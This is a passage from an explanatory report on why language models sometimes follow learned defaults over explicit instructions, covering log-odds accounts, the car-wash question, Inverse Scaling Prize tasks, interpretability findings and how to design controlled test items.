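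Busse (2002), in a thesis on analysing accidents, notes that psychological taxonomies often come without support for classifying events, so the analyst has to decide alone which category an event belongs in. A team can reduce this problem by writing down in advance what counts as adopting, misreading or rejecting an instruction, and having two people classify the same traces separately. If they often disagree about whether an event is a mistake or a violation, as they might over the infertile rabbits, the team should merge those two categories in its counts.

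## How a strong pattern outweighs an instruction

An agent may run npm even when its context includes an instruction to use pnpm and it can produce the correct pnpm commands. The simplest explanation is that training favours npm, the instruction favours pnpm, and the stronger influence usually determines which one the agent runs. The instruction can therefore make pnpm much more likely and still leave npm as the more likely choice.

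### Adding up the log-odds

The size of each influence is easiest to express in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's. At log-odds of 0, the two options are equally likely. At +5, the default is about 150 times as likely as the alternative, and at −5 it is the other way round. The simplest account is a subtraction:

log-odds of the default with the instruction = log-odds without it − worth of the instruction

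Suppose the default starts at +5, so the agent follows it 99.3 per cent of the time without an instruction. The table shows how instructions of different strengths affect a single decision and a run of 20 independent decisions of the same kind.

| Worth of the instruction | Log-odds of the default | Default followed at one decision | At least one override in 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | 73% | almost 100% |
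| 7 | −2 | 12% | 92% |
| 9 | −4 | 1.8% | 30% |
| 11 | −6 | 0.25% | 5% |

An instruction worth 4 cuts the odds of the default by a factor of 55, but the agent still follows the default nearly three times in four. A developer who saw only the agent's commands would probably conclude that it had ignored the instruction. With an instruction worth 7, the agent will usually pass a single test, but in most long runs it will still follow the default at least once.

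If the program running the model always takes the most probable token instead of sampling, an instruction worth 4 fails every time and one worth 7 works every time.

Adding the effects of the pattern and the instruction is a reasonable starting point because each of a model's components adds to a running total, from which the model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the log-odds between them. However, an instruction may add different amounts in different situations.

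An investigator can estimate an instruction's effect by counting the agent's choices with and without it. In the invented example from the previous section, without the pnpm line, the agent ran npm 184 times and pnpm 6 times, which gives log-odds for npm of log(184/6) = +3.4. With the line, it ran npm 18 times and pnpm 176 times, which gives −2.3. The line therefore lowered the log-odds by about 5.7.

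That figure may average over two different kinds of run, because an agent usually writes some text before it acts. Suppose that in 90 per cent of runs the agent first restates the pnpm rule, and then uses npm only 1 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent, it doesn't mention the rule and uses npm 81 per cent of the time. The overall rate is 9 per cent, as in the example, but nine in ten overrides come from runs that never mentioned the rule.

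### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told the chat assistants Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four told him to walk, even though he needed the car there (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). His post spread widely, and the company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models. Only five answered correctly every time.

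The user's goal implies that the car must be there, but nobody states this, so answering "walk" does not strictly override an explicit instruction. The question is still useful here because it sets a familiar pattern (walking short distances) against a condition that should decide the answer, and an experimenter can vary the strength of the pattern by changing only the distance.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested seven models with public weights. They put the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured the log-odds of "walk" against "drive". For comparison, they asked the same question about a coffee shop, where walking is fine if it is close. If the models treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, they would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. If they treated it as just one influence among others, the curve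 of log-odds against distance would have the same shape for the car wash as for the coffee shop, but sit lower.

The curves matched the second prediction fairly well. In every model, the preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance, much as it did for coffee. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. Positive numbers in the table mean the model preferred walking.

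| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift over all distances | Shortest tested distance at which it favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
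| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Qwen3-4B shows the largest shift but still recommends walking, because it has a strong preference for walking short distances. GPT-OSS-120B answers correctly despite one of the smaller shifts, because it barely favours walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the requirement has more influence on it than on the other models.

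The shift varies more with distance than the simple subtraction implies. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over all distances. Correlation doesn't measure this variation, since two falling curves correlate strongly even when one is much flatter. The comparison also changes more than the requirement, because a question about a car wash mentions a car. That mention may make "drive" more likely whether or not the model accounts for where the car needs to be.

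Li and colleagues also measured the models' preferences immediately after the question, without letting them write any reasoning. Those preferences may not predict what a model says when it answers freely. A separate set of 500 everyday prompts included some in which, as at the car wash, an object had to be at the destination. Qwen3-32B answered 54 per cent of these correctly, although it had favoured walking on all 18 prompts in the car-wash experiment and its two variants. GPT-OSS-120B answered only 32 per cent correctly.

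The larger set supports the idea that a pattern's strength matters. It includes 19 scenarios, each in three versions, such as a car wash that is 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Across 14 models, average accuracy rose from 70 to 76 to 84 per cent as the misleading cue weakened.

A default can also produce the right answer. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removed the hidden requirement and reversed the best choice. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the requirement applied, but in 18 per cent of its answers it acted as if the requirement applied when it did not. GPT-5.4 did this in 31 per cent of its answers, and human raters in about 10 per cent. A model that always chose the cautious option would score well on a test with only questions where the requirement applies.

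Stating the requirement helped a great deal where models had missed it. Llama 4 Scout failed to act on the implied requirement in about 20 per cent of its answers, and adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised its score by 16 points. GPT-OSS-120B missed the requirement in 13 per cent of its answers and gained 12 points. The car-wash shifts therefore probably understate how much an explicit instruction helps.

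The clause has to state the requirement itself, however. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times whether to walk or drive to a car wash, and it never recommended driving. When the prompt gave it an expert role and said that the user's car was parked in the driveway, it recommended driving in 6 of 20 runs. It did much better when the prompt made it write down the goal first. After failing on the bare question, it corrected itself 95 per cent of the time when asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. This follow-up is a leading question, but the recoveries suggest that the model could work out that the car had to be at the car wash and had not used that fact in its first answer.

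### Common answers and rare ones

The idea that a model's output depends partly on how common that output is goes back to earlier work on deterministic tasks, where it should not matter at all. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived it from Bayes' rule, which gives the log-odds between two outputs A and B as a sum:

log [P(A | input) / P(B | input)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + log [P(input | A) / P(input | B)]

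The term after the equals sign measures how common A is compared with B, before considering the input. The last term measures how much better the input fits A. In a task with one correct answer, a perfect model would give every other answer no chance of fitting, so it wouldn't matter how common each was. A real model's estimates are imperfect, so it gives several answers some chance of fitting, and the more common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues suppose only that training for prediction should make models behave as if they did this calculation, not that models actually do it.

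"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks such as decoding a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. When GPT-4 had to put a reversed list of words back in order, its accuracy was 97 per cent for ordinary sentences and 53 per cent for improbable strings. In one cipher message, it changed the invented name "Annathon" to "Annabeth", although the letters fully determined the name.

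Improbable text might be harder for a model simply because less of it appears in the training data. McCoy and colleagues also had GPT-4 encode messages, so that the unusual text was in the input. Accuracy fell from 21 per cent on probable text to 11 per cent on improbable text, a smaller drop than in decoding. This suggests that unfamiliar words explain part of the effect, and that the model's tendency to produce probable output adds to it.

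The effect persisted in OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. When McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it the same kinds of task in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, its cipher accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning before an improbable answer. The difference between common and rare *tasks* had mostly disappeared, but returned when the tasks were harder. For example, o1 sorted ordinary word lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when every word began with the letter *i*, it did substantially better at alphabetical order. This fits the Bayesian argument, in which the prior probability of an answer matters most when the input leaves the answer uncertain.

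More recent models show a related pattern. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) altered the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle with three doors, so that the contestant should keep the original door. Several models still gave the famous answer, "switch".

### Competing actions in models of human slips

Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, proposed the same kind of competition in human action. Schemas for routine actions compete, and the winner controls behaviour. In their account, deliberate attention only biases the competition rather than choosing the action outright, and people need it when an action is new, dangerous or requires planning. An instruction has much the same role in the log-odds account.

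*Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* (Cooper and Shallice, 2000) describes a computer simulation of the theory, applied to making coffee. Its units form a hierarchy, with the whole task at the top, subtasks such as adding sugar below it, and single movements at the bottom. Higher units activate lower ones, and competing units suppress each other. Weakening the influence of the higher units made the simulation leave out steps, while weakening the suppression between competing units made it repeat steps.

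Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, objected that the designers had to build this hierarchy by hand, and that real routines do not divide so neatly. They describe a waiter with three regular customers, one who takes no sugar in his coffee, one who takes one scoop, and one who takes two. A single unit for adding sugar could not vary the amount by customer, but three separate units would ignore almost everything the three actions have in common.

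Botvinick and Plaut instead used a *recurrent network*, which feeds its internal state back into itself at every step. The network learned its routines from examples, and no unit in it stands for a schema. It keeps track of which task it is doing, and how far it has got, in a pattern spread over many units. When Botvinick and Plaut disturbed that pattern, the network made errors like everyday slips, including some that resemble capture errors. The model also predicts that interrupting a subtask in the middle will cause more slips at the next decision point than interrupting it at the end. Botvinick and Bylsma confirmed this in 2005 with people who were frequently interrupted while making coffee.

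The two camps later disagreed about whether the hierarchy is necessary. In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006), Botvinick and Plaut replied that a critique by Cooper and Shallice had mistaken details of the simulation for matters of theory.

Like Botvinick and Plaut's network, a language model learned its routines from examples, and nobody built in a unit for npm. But the network kept its task only in a changing internal state, so a disturbance could erase the goal. A language model can draw on the written instruction at every token, as long as the instruction is still in the context. Disturbed memory is therefore a better parallel for a lapse, while Cooper and Shallice's competition is closer to an override that happens with the instruction still in the context.

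### Recalled facts against the context

When a model's weights are public, researchers can measure how much each component adds to the score of each possible answer. They can then check whether text that failed to change the output still had an effect inside the model. Most of this work is on cases where a fact learned in training conflicts with a statement in the context.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that the capital of Poland was London, then asked for the capital of Poland. They repeated this with every pairing of 248 countries with other countries' capitals. The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more often the model gave the capital it had memorised, as one would expect if more training on a fact strengthens the default. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, also gave the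 memorised capital more often.

Models do not always favor outputs that are common in the training data. They were less likely to accept a false capital that appeared there often, such as Beijing, than an obscure one, such as Palikir, possibly because they strongly associate Beijing with China, which counts against it as the capital of Poland. The strength of a default may therefore also depend on what the model has learned about the alternative.

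Yu and colleagues then looked for the components responsible, concentrating on *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is about to produce the next one. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they found a head that consistently favoured the memorised capital. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the context to 88 per cent and cut memorised answers to 4 per cent. This shows that the context's answer was available to the model and that a small change was enough to bring it out. Because the negative number reverses the head's influence, the experiment does not show whether the model would have given the context's answer if the head had merely been silenced.

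In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts that begin with "Redefine:", state that Google developed the iPhone, and then start the same sentence again for the model to finish. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, repeated the context's answer 96 per cent of the time. Two attention heads in its last layers accounted for about 70 per cent of the total opposition to that answer. They attended to the word "Google" in the context and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to that word by five, the model gave the memorised fact in about half of cases, up from 4 per cent.

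The memorised fact also won more often when the two answers were similar in meaning. People are likewise more likely to make capture errors when two activities resemble each other.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated this work and found a problem with the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model gives correctly when the prompt leaves out the false statement. For GPT-2 small, 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts met that condition, so for nearly half the prompts the true answer was not the model's default. The main findings held after Dotsinski and colleagues reselected the prompts, both for GPT-2 small and for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

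The findings carried over less well to other settings. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the mechanism was much less concentrated in particular attention heads. Changing the heads also had little effect for topics that were rare in the original data. And when the prompt asked a question instead of repeating the false sentence, or began with a word other than "Redefine", the score for the answer given in the context fell markedly. Much of that score had apparently come from copying a repeated sentence, which is different from following an instruction.

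### When the instruction forbids a word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tests something closer to an override, because its prompts contain a direct instruction. Each of the 2,500 prompts has an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and an instruction not to use that word. Rana measured how likely Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was to give the word without the ban, then sampled 16 answers per prompt with the ban in place. The model broke the ban in 5 per cent of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44 per cent when it was 0.8 or more.

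The average therefore rises with the strength of the default, as the log-odds account predicts, but individual prompts vary widely. Among prompts with an original probability of at least 0.8, the model's most probable answer obeyed the ban in 465 cases and broke it in 438. The ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in the obedient cases, to 0.10 or less, but by an average of only 0.19 in the others. Some gap is unavoidable because Rana sorted the prompts by this outcome, but such a large gap suggests that the same instruction reduces the word's probability far more in some prompts than in others, which a constant subtraction does not capture.

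Rana divided the 624 failures by what the ban did to the word's probability:

- In 40 per cent, the ban lowered it by more than 0.1, but not by enough.
- In 33 per cent, the ban lowered it by 0.1 or less.
- In 27 per cent, the ban raised it. This also happened in 13 per cent of the successes.

The middle group may include instructions that had a considerable effect. If a word starts at a probability of 0.999, an instruction that lowers its log-odds by 4 reduces the probability only to about 0.95. Rana's scale counts this as little change, although the odds of the word have fallen by a factor of 55. The share of failures in which the instruction had an effect but was outweighed could therefore be well above 40 per cent.

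Just before answering, the model gave the words "Do not" as much attention when it failed as when it succeeded, so it did not fail simply by overlooking the ban. Failures and successes diverged only in the last six of its 28 layers. In those layers, the *feed-forward networks*, which process each position separately, pushed towards the forbidden word in both groups, while attention pushed against it. In the failures, the feed-forward push was stronger and the attention push was weaker. Without the ban, these contributions were nearly the same for both groups, so the difference arose from how the model processed the instruction.

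To test whether these layers cause the outcome, Rana replaced the model's internal state at the answer position with its state from a run without the ban. This had no effect in the early layers. In runs where the model obeyed the ban, replacing the state in the last two layers raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 to 0.38, so those layers had been carrying the instruction's effect. In runs where the model failed, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 0.15, as if the ban had been promoting the word. But the test drew equally from weak and strong defaults, while 70 per cent of all failures came from the strongest group. It therefore gives too much weight to failures with weak defaults, where the ban usually did raise the word's probability.

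In these small models, then, text that fails to control the output often affects it too weakly, and sometimes pushes it in the wrong direction. It is less clear how often an instruction has no effect at all. Rana's results come from a single model giving one-word answers, and nobody has shown that these kinds of failure occur in the same proportions when a large agent chooses a command.

An investigator who cannot see inside a model can still separate these cases by estimating the instruction's worth from reruns. A worth near zero means the instruction had no measurable effect, a positive worth smaller than the default means it was too weak, and a negative worth means it backfired. This is difficult when the default is very strong. If an agent uses npm in all 200 runs without the instruction, the default could be anywhere above about +4, and the instruction's worth is equally uncertain. Adding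 a weak hint towards pnpm to both sets of runs can weaken the default enough to measure it with 200 runs.

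## Testing with memorised text and redefined words

Norman's driver missed the fish shop because the route there and the route home begin on the same road. A tester can set up the same situation in text by opening a prompt with words the model has memorised and asking for a different ending. This is about the purest available test of a capture error, because the tester knows the habitual ending word for word and the task takes no calculation and almost no knowledge.

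### What makes a text memorised

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) define a string as *extractable* with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with k tokens that directly precede it in the training data, always choosing the most probable next token.

They applied this to GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on public data. They drew about 500,000 passages from that data, deliberately including many that appear in it more than once. Each model received all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and had to reproduce those 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly.

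The share of extractable passages grew with three things:

- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points.
- **Repetition.** Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, and the share rose steadily with the logarithm of the count, up to about 900 copies.
- **Length of the prompt.** The largest model completed 33 per cent of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent after 450.

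Some text is so predictable that a model could complete it without having seen it. To measure how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-Neo models and to GPT-2 models, which had different training data. A GPT-Neo model completed 40 per cent of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size completed about 6 per cent, mostly number sequences and stock phrases.

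Later work mostly supports these relationships. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) still cites log-linear growth in memorisation with model size for pretrained models, but notes that much less is known about models after further training. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which leaving duplicates in the training data led to ten times as much memorised output. *Apertus* (2025) describes an exception: two models whose developers inserted book passages into the training data up to 128 times. Neither model reproduced the passages, even when prompted with 5,000 tokens. The developers had used Goldfish loss, a training method that skips some tokens so that the model never learns an unbroken sequence.

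A text can also influence a model that cannot recite it. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on data with chosen sentences inserted a known number of times. The models began to favour an inserted sentence over a paraphrase of it after as few as four repetitions.

A tester therefore has to check that the model under test produces the usual ending of a quotation. The tester can also strengthen or weaken the default, while keeping the instruction the same, by quoting more or less of a memorised passage before the point where the output should differ from the original. If the log-odds account is right, overrides should become more common as the quoted part gets longer.

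### Three tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize

If larger models memorise more, they may also be harder to steer away from what they have memorised. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest that offered money for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that it drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes. They attribute four of the winners to a "strong prior", meaning that the model repeats what it learned in training instead of following the prompt. One of the four concerns commands hidden in a model's input, which is a security problem, and the other three test whether learned defaults override explicit instructions.

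| Task | Items | Example | Instructed answer | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 936 | Write a quote ending in "heavy" that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" | heavy | fonder |
| Resisting Correction | 7,344 | Repeat a sentence in which "priors" is misspelt as "prios" | prios | priors |
| Redefine | 1,244 | Redefine π as 462, then give its first digit | 4 | 3 |

The scoring program counted an item as correct if the model assigned the instructed answer a higher probability than the usual one. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. A score well below that shows a bias towards the usual answer, since merely failing to understand the task would not produce one.

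Crowd workers found all three tasks easy and agreed with the answer key on every item in a sample of at least 50 per task. McKenzie and colleagues wanted this check because better models would almost certainly score worse on true-or-false questions if the labels were switched.

They tested GPT-2, GPT-3, OPT, several series of unreleased Anthropic models, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Some had further training to follow instructions. Results for Google's PaLM, and for GPT-4 on some tasks, came after the contest. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

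On Memo Trap, most model series got steadily worse as the models got larger. The two exceptions, OPT and PaLM, improved slightly at their largest sizes but still fell overall from above chance to below it. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

Redefine gave noisier curves, but the largest model in every series did worse than the smallest. All the series started above chance, and more than half ended at or below it.

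On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the misspelt word, while larger ones more often corrected it. The largest model beat the smallest only in the Chinchilla series. Accuracy fell more steeply with size in two series that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained further using human judgements of the output. That training may have added its own default of correcting spelling, since people usually want that.

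The same kind of failure occurs in code. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes Python programs that begin by swapping the names of two built-in functions, so that `len` prints and `print` measures length. The rest of the program must then use the swapped names. Larger models more strongly preferred code that used the names in their usual way, which was wrong after the swap.

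### Larger and newer models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all eleven prize tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six tasks, including Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, the results were U-shaped, with accuracy falling and then rising again as models grew. Accuracy fell throughout on four tasks, including Redefine, and rose on one.

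| Task and prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Memo Trap, one solved example added | 55.9% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 57.8% |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Resisting Correction, one solved example added | 95.2% | 90.9% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Redefine, one solved example added | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |

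The recovery was partial. Without a solved example, the largest model did worse than the smallest on all three tasks, and it was still below chance on Memo Trap. One example raised the largest model's score on every task, by 25 points on Redefine. Its Memo Trap score was 65.9 per cent with one example and 82.5 per cent when that example also showed step-by-step reasoning.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as reciting the quotation. On their account, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models ignore it. This fits Memo Trap, where the smallest model scored close to chance. It fits the other two tests less well, because the smallest model scored 93 per cent on Resisting Correction and 72 per cent on Redefine. The log-odds account can explain all three results if the default and the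 instruction's effect both grow with model size, and accuracy falls while the default grows faster. But nobody measured the two separately in these models, so this explanation is also a guess.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), published in November, reports a new run of the 1,244 Redefine items. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8 per cent of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 per cent. When Wu and Xiao deleted the redefinition, both models gave the usual meaning about 98 per cent of the time, so their defaults were still strong, but the instruction nearly always overrode them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also a recent model, followed the new meaning on only 63.0 per cent of the items.

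Recent evidence is scarcer for the other two tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested reasoning models on all three, and longer reasoning mostly left accuracy on the prize tasks unchanged or improved it.

A high score on Redefine doesn't guarantee that a model will apply definitions well in real documents. Wu and Xiao also asked GPT-5.6-terra 1,500 questions about commercial contracts, in a sample weighted towards hard ones. Supplying the contract's own definitions raised its accuracy only from 78.7 to 84.0 per cent. The definitions corrected 163 of its 320 errors but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some of this is probably due to flawed questions. A language model wrote the questions and their answer keys, and when one of the researchers checked 27, most of them chosen because they looked doubtful, they found only 10 of the keys correct.

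Asking a model the same question again is a poor way to detect that a definition is missing from its context. Wu and Xiao tested an earlier DeepSeek model on invented vocabularies without giving it the definitions. It got 44 per cent of questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25 per cent for made-up words and 15 per cent for words in their usual sense. They then sampled ten more answers to each question. Of the questions about redefined words that the model had first got wrong, a majority vote was still wrong on 65 per cent.

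### Interference that accuracy does not show

A model can give the instructed answer and still be close to giving the usual one. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measures the pressure towards the usual answer with a design borrowed from the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word and do worse when the word names a different colour.

In one item, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to complete a sentence with a word related to "doctor". The instructed answer is "forest" and the familiar one is "hospital". In the control, a neutral word such as "class" replaces "doctor" in both the definition and the question. The two possible answers stay the same, so their frequency or length cannot explain a difference in the model's responses to the two prompts.

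preference = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

interference = preference with the bland word − preference with the familiar word

For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, the preference fell from an average of 16.64 with six bland words to 8.03 with "doctor", an interference of 8.61. A preference of 8.03 still makes "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital", so an accuracy test would have recorded a success and missed the interference.

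Wang tested 176 items, each in four wordings, on 11 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference was positive in every model. The fourth column of the table shows this average as the factor by which the familiar word reduced the odds of the instructed answer.

| Kind of redefinition | Example, with the familiar answer | Interference | Cut in the odds | Cases with positive interference |
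|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | "apple" means "river" (fruit) | 3.97 | 53 times | 92% |
| Another sense or a name | "jaguar" means "car" (animal) | 2.66 | 14 times | 86% |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" (sewing) | 2.54 | 13 times | 84% |
| Antonym | "small" means "big" (tiny) | 1.16 | 3 times | 70% |

The low figure for antonyms is hard to interpret. It seems to conflict with Ortu and colleagues' finding that models give the memorised answer more often when the two answers are similar in meaning, since "big" and "tiny" are closer in meaning than "river" and "fruit". But the model had to give a synonym of the word in the antonym items and a related word in the others, so the difference in question may account for some of the gap.

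In the three kinds other than antonyms, stronger defaults produced more interference, as the log-odds account predicts, but the effect was much smaller than it would be if every definition subtracted a fixed amount from the preference for the familiar answer. Wang measured each default by asking the question with no definition. Under fixed subtraction, nearly all of any extra preference for the familiar answer should remain when the definition is added, but only 15 to 20 per cent did. Differences in how common the two answers are would reduce that share somewhat, because they also affect the control prompt. Still, the definition seems to cancel most of the familiar association. For antonyms, the strength of the default made no clear difference.

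Wang also intervened inside five of the smaller models, using antonym items. Copying the model's internal state from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three words (the defined word, its new meaning, and the word in the question) restored almost all of the lost preference for the instructed answer. When the state for the new meaning came from a different item, the preference fell below its level before the intervention. Both interventions made the familiar answer less likely, but only the first largely preserved the score of the instructed answer. A remedy that weakens the habit can therefore still fail if it weakens the instructed answer more, so a tester should record the two probabilities separately. Wang acknowledges that the comparison is flawed because the other items usually had different new meanings, so their internal states may simply have favoured the wrong word.

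Text after the definition can matter more than the definition's wording. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for 870 ordered pairs of words. For example, when "letter" stood for "mouse", the model had to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Across all pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word ("letter" in this example) from 0 to 59 per cent and cut that of the natural word ("mouse") from 18 to 2 per cent.

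They then inserted one ordinary sentence between the instruction and the question, such as one about a mouse eating crumbs. This made "mouse" the preferred answer again, although the same sentence had almost no effect without the redefinition. A line in a project's documentation that casually uses npm may weaken a pnpm rule in the same way, but nobody has tested this with the same controls.

### A Stroop test in text

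*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave a more literal Stroop test to 54 models with public weights, ranging from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. Each trial contains a colour label and a word, and the model must name the label and ignore the word. The human figures come from an earlier study that used coloured print.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when label and word agree | 92.6% | 97.6% |
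| Correct when they conflict | 55.5% | 92.5% |
| Answered with the written word when they conflict | 37.6% | 4.2% |

When models make errors on conflict trials, they give the written word about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for people. The rate expected by chance depends on the number of colours. With three colours, half of random errors would be the written word.

The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters gave the written word an average of 8.9 percentage points more often than people did, compared with 33.4 points for the whole set. Only four of the nine exceeded the human rate. The trend on Memo Trap is the opposite, possibly because larger models memorise quotations more strongly. In the text Stroop test, both answers are in the prompt, so a larger model has no stronger memory to override.

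The test is weaker evidence about learned defaults than it first appears. In people, the lifelong habit of reading competes with naming a colour, whereas a model reads both the label and the word as text. Hou and colleagues compare trials with and without conflict, not runs with and without the instruction, so the result does not establish that models name the word by default. They may just have trouble choosing between two pieces of text.

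The comparison with people is also loose, because no people took the text version and those tested worked under time pressure, while the models did not. Passing the easy trials doesn't show that a model understood the task, because a model that always reads the word would get all of them right.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, found a similar problem with the flanker task, which asks for a response to the middle letter of a string and not to its neighbours. Six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters were nearly perfect when all the letters called for the same response, and only about 40 to 60 per cent correct when the neighbours called for the other one. People manage 93 to 96 per cent. The models may have failed to suppress the neighbours, or they may have been unable to find the middle of a string, which would be a failure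 of ability and not an override.

### Writing the items and their controls

One memorised phrase is enough to build most of the controls that these studies used. In this invented set, the first two rows show that a default exists and sometimes overrides the instruction, and the other rows rule out competing explanations.

| Opening | Instruction | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Absence makes the heart grow | None | Strength of the memorised ending |
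| Absence makes the heart grow | End with "heavy" | How often the memorised ending wins |
| Absence makes the heart grow | End with "fonder" | Errors when habit and instruction agree |
| Distance makes the parcel grow | End with "heavy" | Ability to follow the instruction when nothing memorised competes |
| Absence makes the heart grow | A remark that contains "heavy" but asks for nothing | Effect of merely mentioning the word |

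The last row is a control, included because Goworek and Dubossarsky found that a redefinition raised the probability of the words it mentioned even in sentences where it did not apply. Without this control, some of an instruction's apparent effect may come from repeating those words.

In these tests, the instruction must rule out the usual continuation. If a model is told to end a sentence in "heavy" and writes "Absence makes the heart grow fonder, but the suitcase heavy", it has obeyed, but a test that checks only the next word marks it wrong. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Memo Trap and suggest putting a full stop after each option. They also concede that the instruction in another prize task, to end a pattern "unexpectedly", is underspecified.

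Correct answers should vary too. In a prize task on logic, the right answer was always "Yes", and most models scored either nearly 100 per cent or nearly zero. A general bias towards answering "Yes" or "No" would produce the same scores.

Comparing the probabilities of two fixed answers takes little compute and detects interference that has not yet caused an error. But with only two options, every error matches the default. Letting the model write freely avoids this problem and shows what it would do in practice. De Langis and colleagues recommend recording both the probabilities and the free response. If the two fixed answers differ in length, the tester should also check that the result holds after averaging over tokens, because longer answers tend to get lower probabilities.

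Wording can change the size of the effect considerably. Wang measured an average interference of 3.15 when the prompt presented the redefinition as a rule of a game and 1.75 when it presented it as part of a technical document. A result from one wording may therefore reflect the wording as much as the model. De Langis and colleagues ran each item in 30 versions, combining three paraphrases of the instructions with ten layouts.

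Finally, the tester should write new items, because the Inverse Scaling Prize datasets have been public for years and a recent model may have learned their answers during training. Nobody has established how much this contributes to GPT-6-astra's near-perfect score on Redefine. New items are easy to make, because the tester can write a different ending for any quotation that the model completes reliably.

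## Testing with altered versions of familiar tasks

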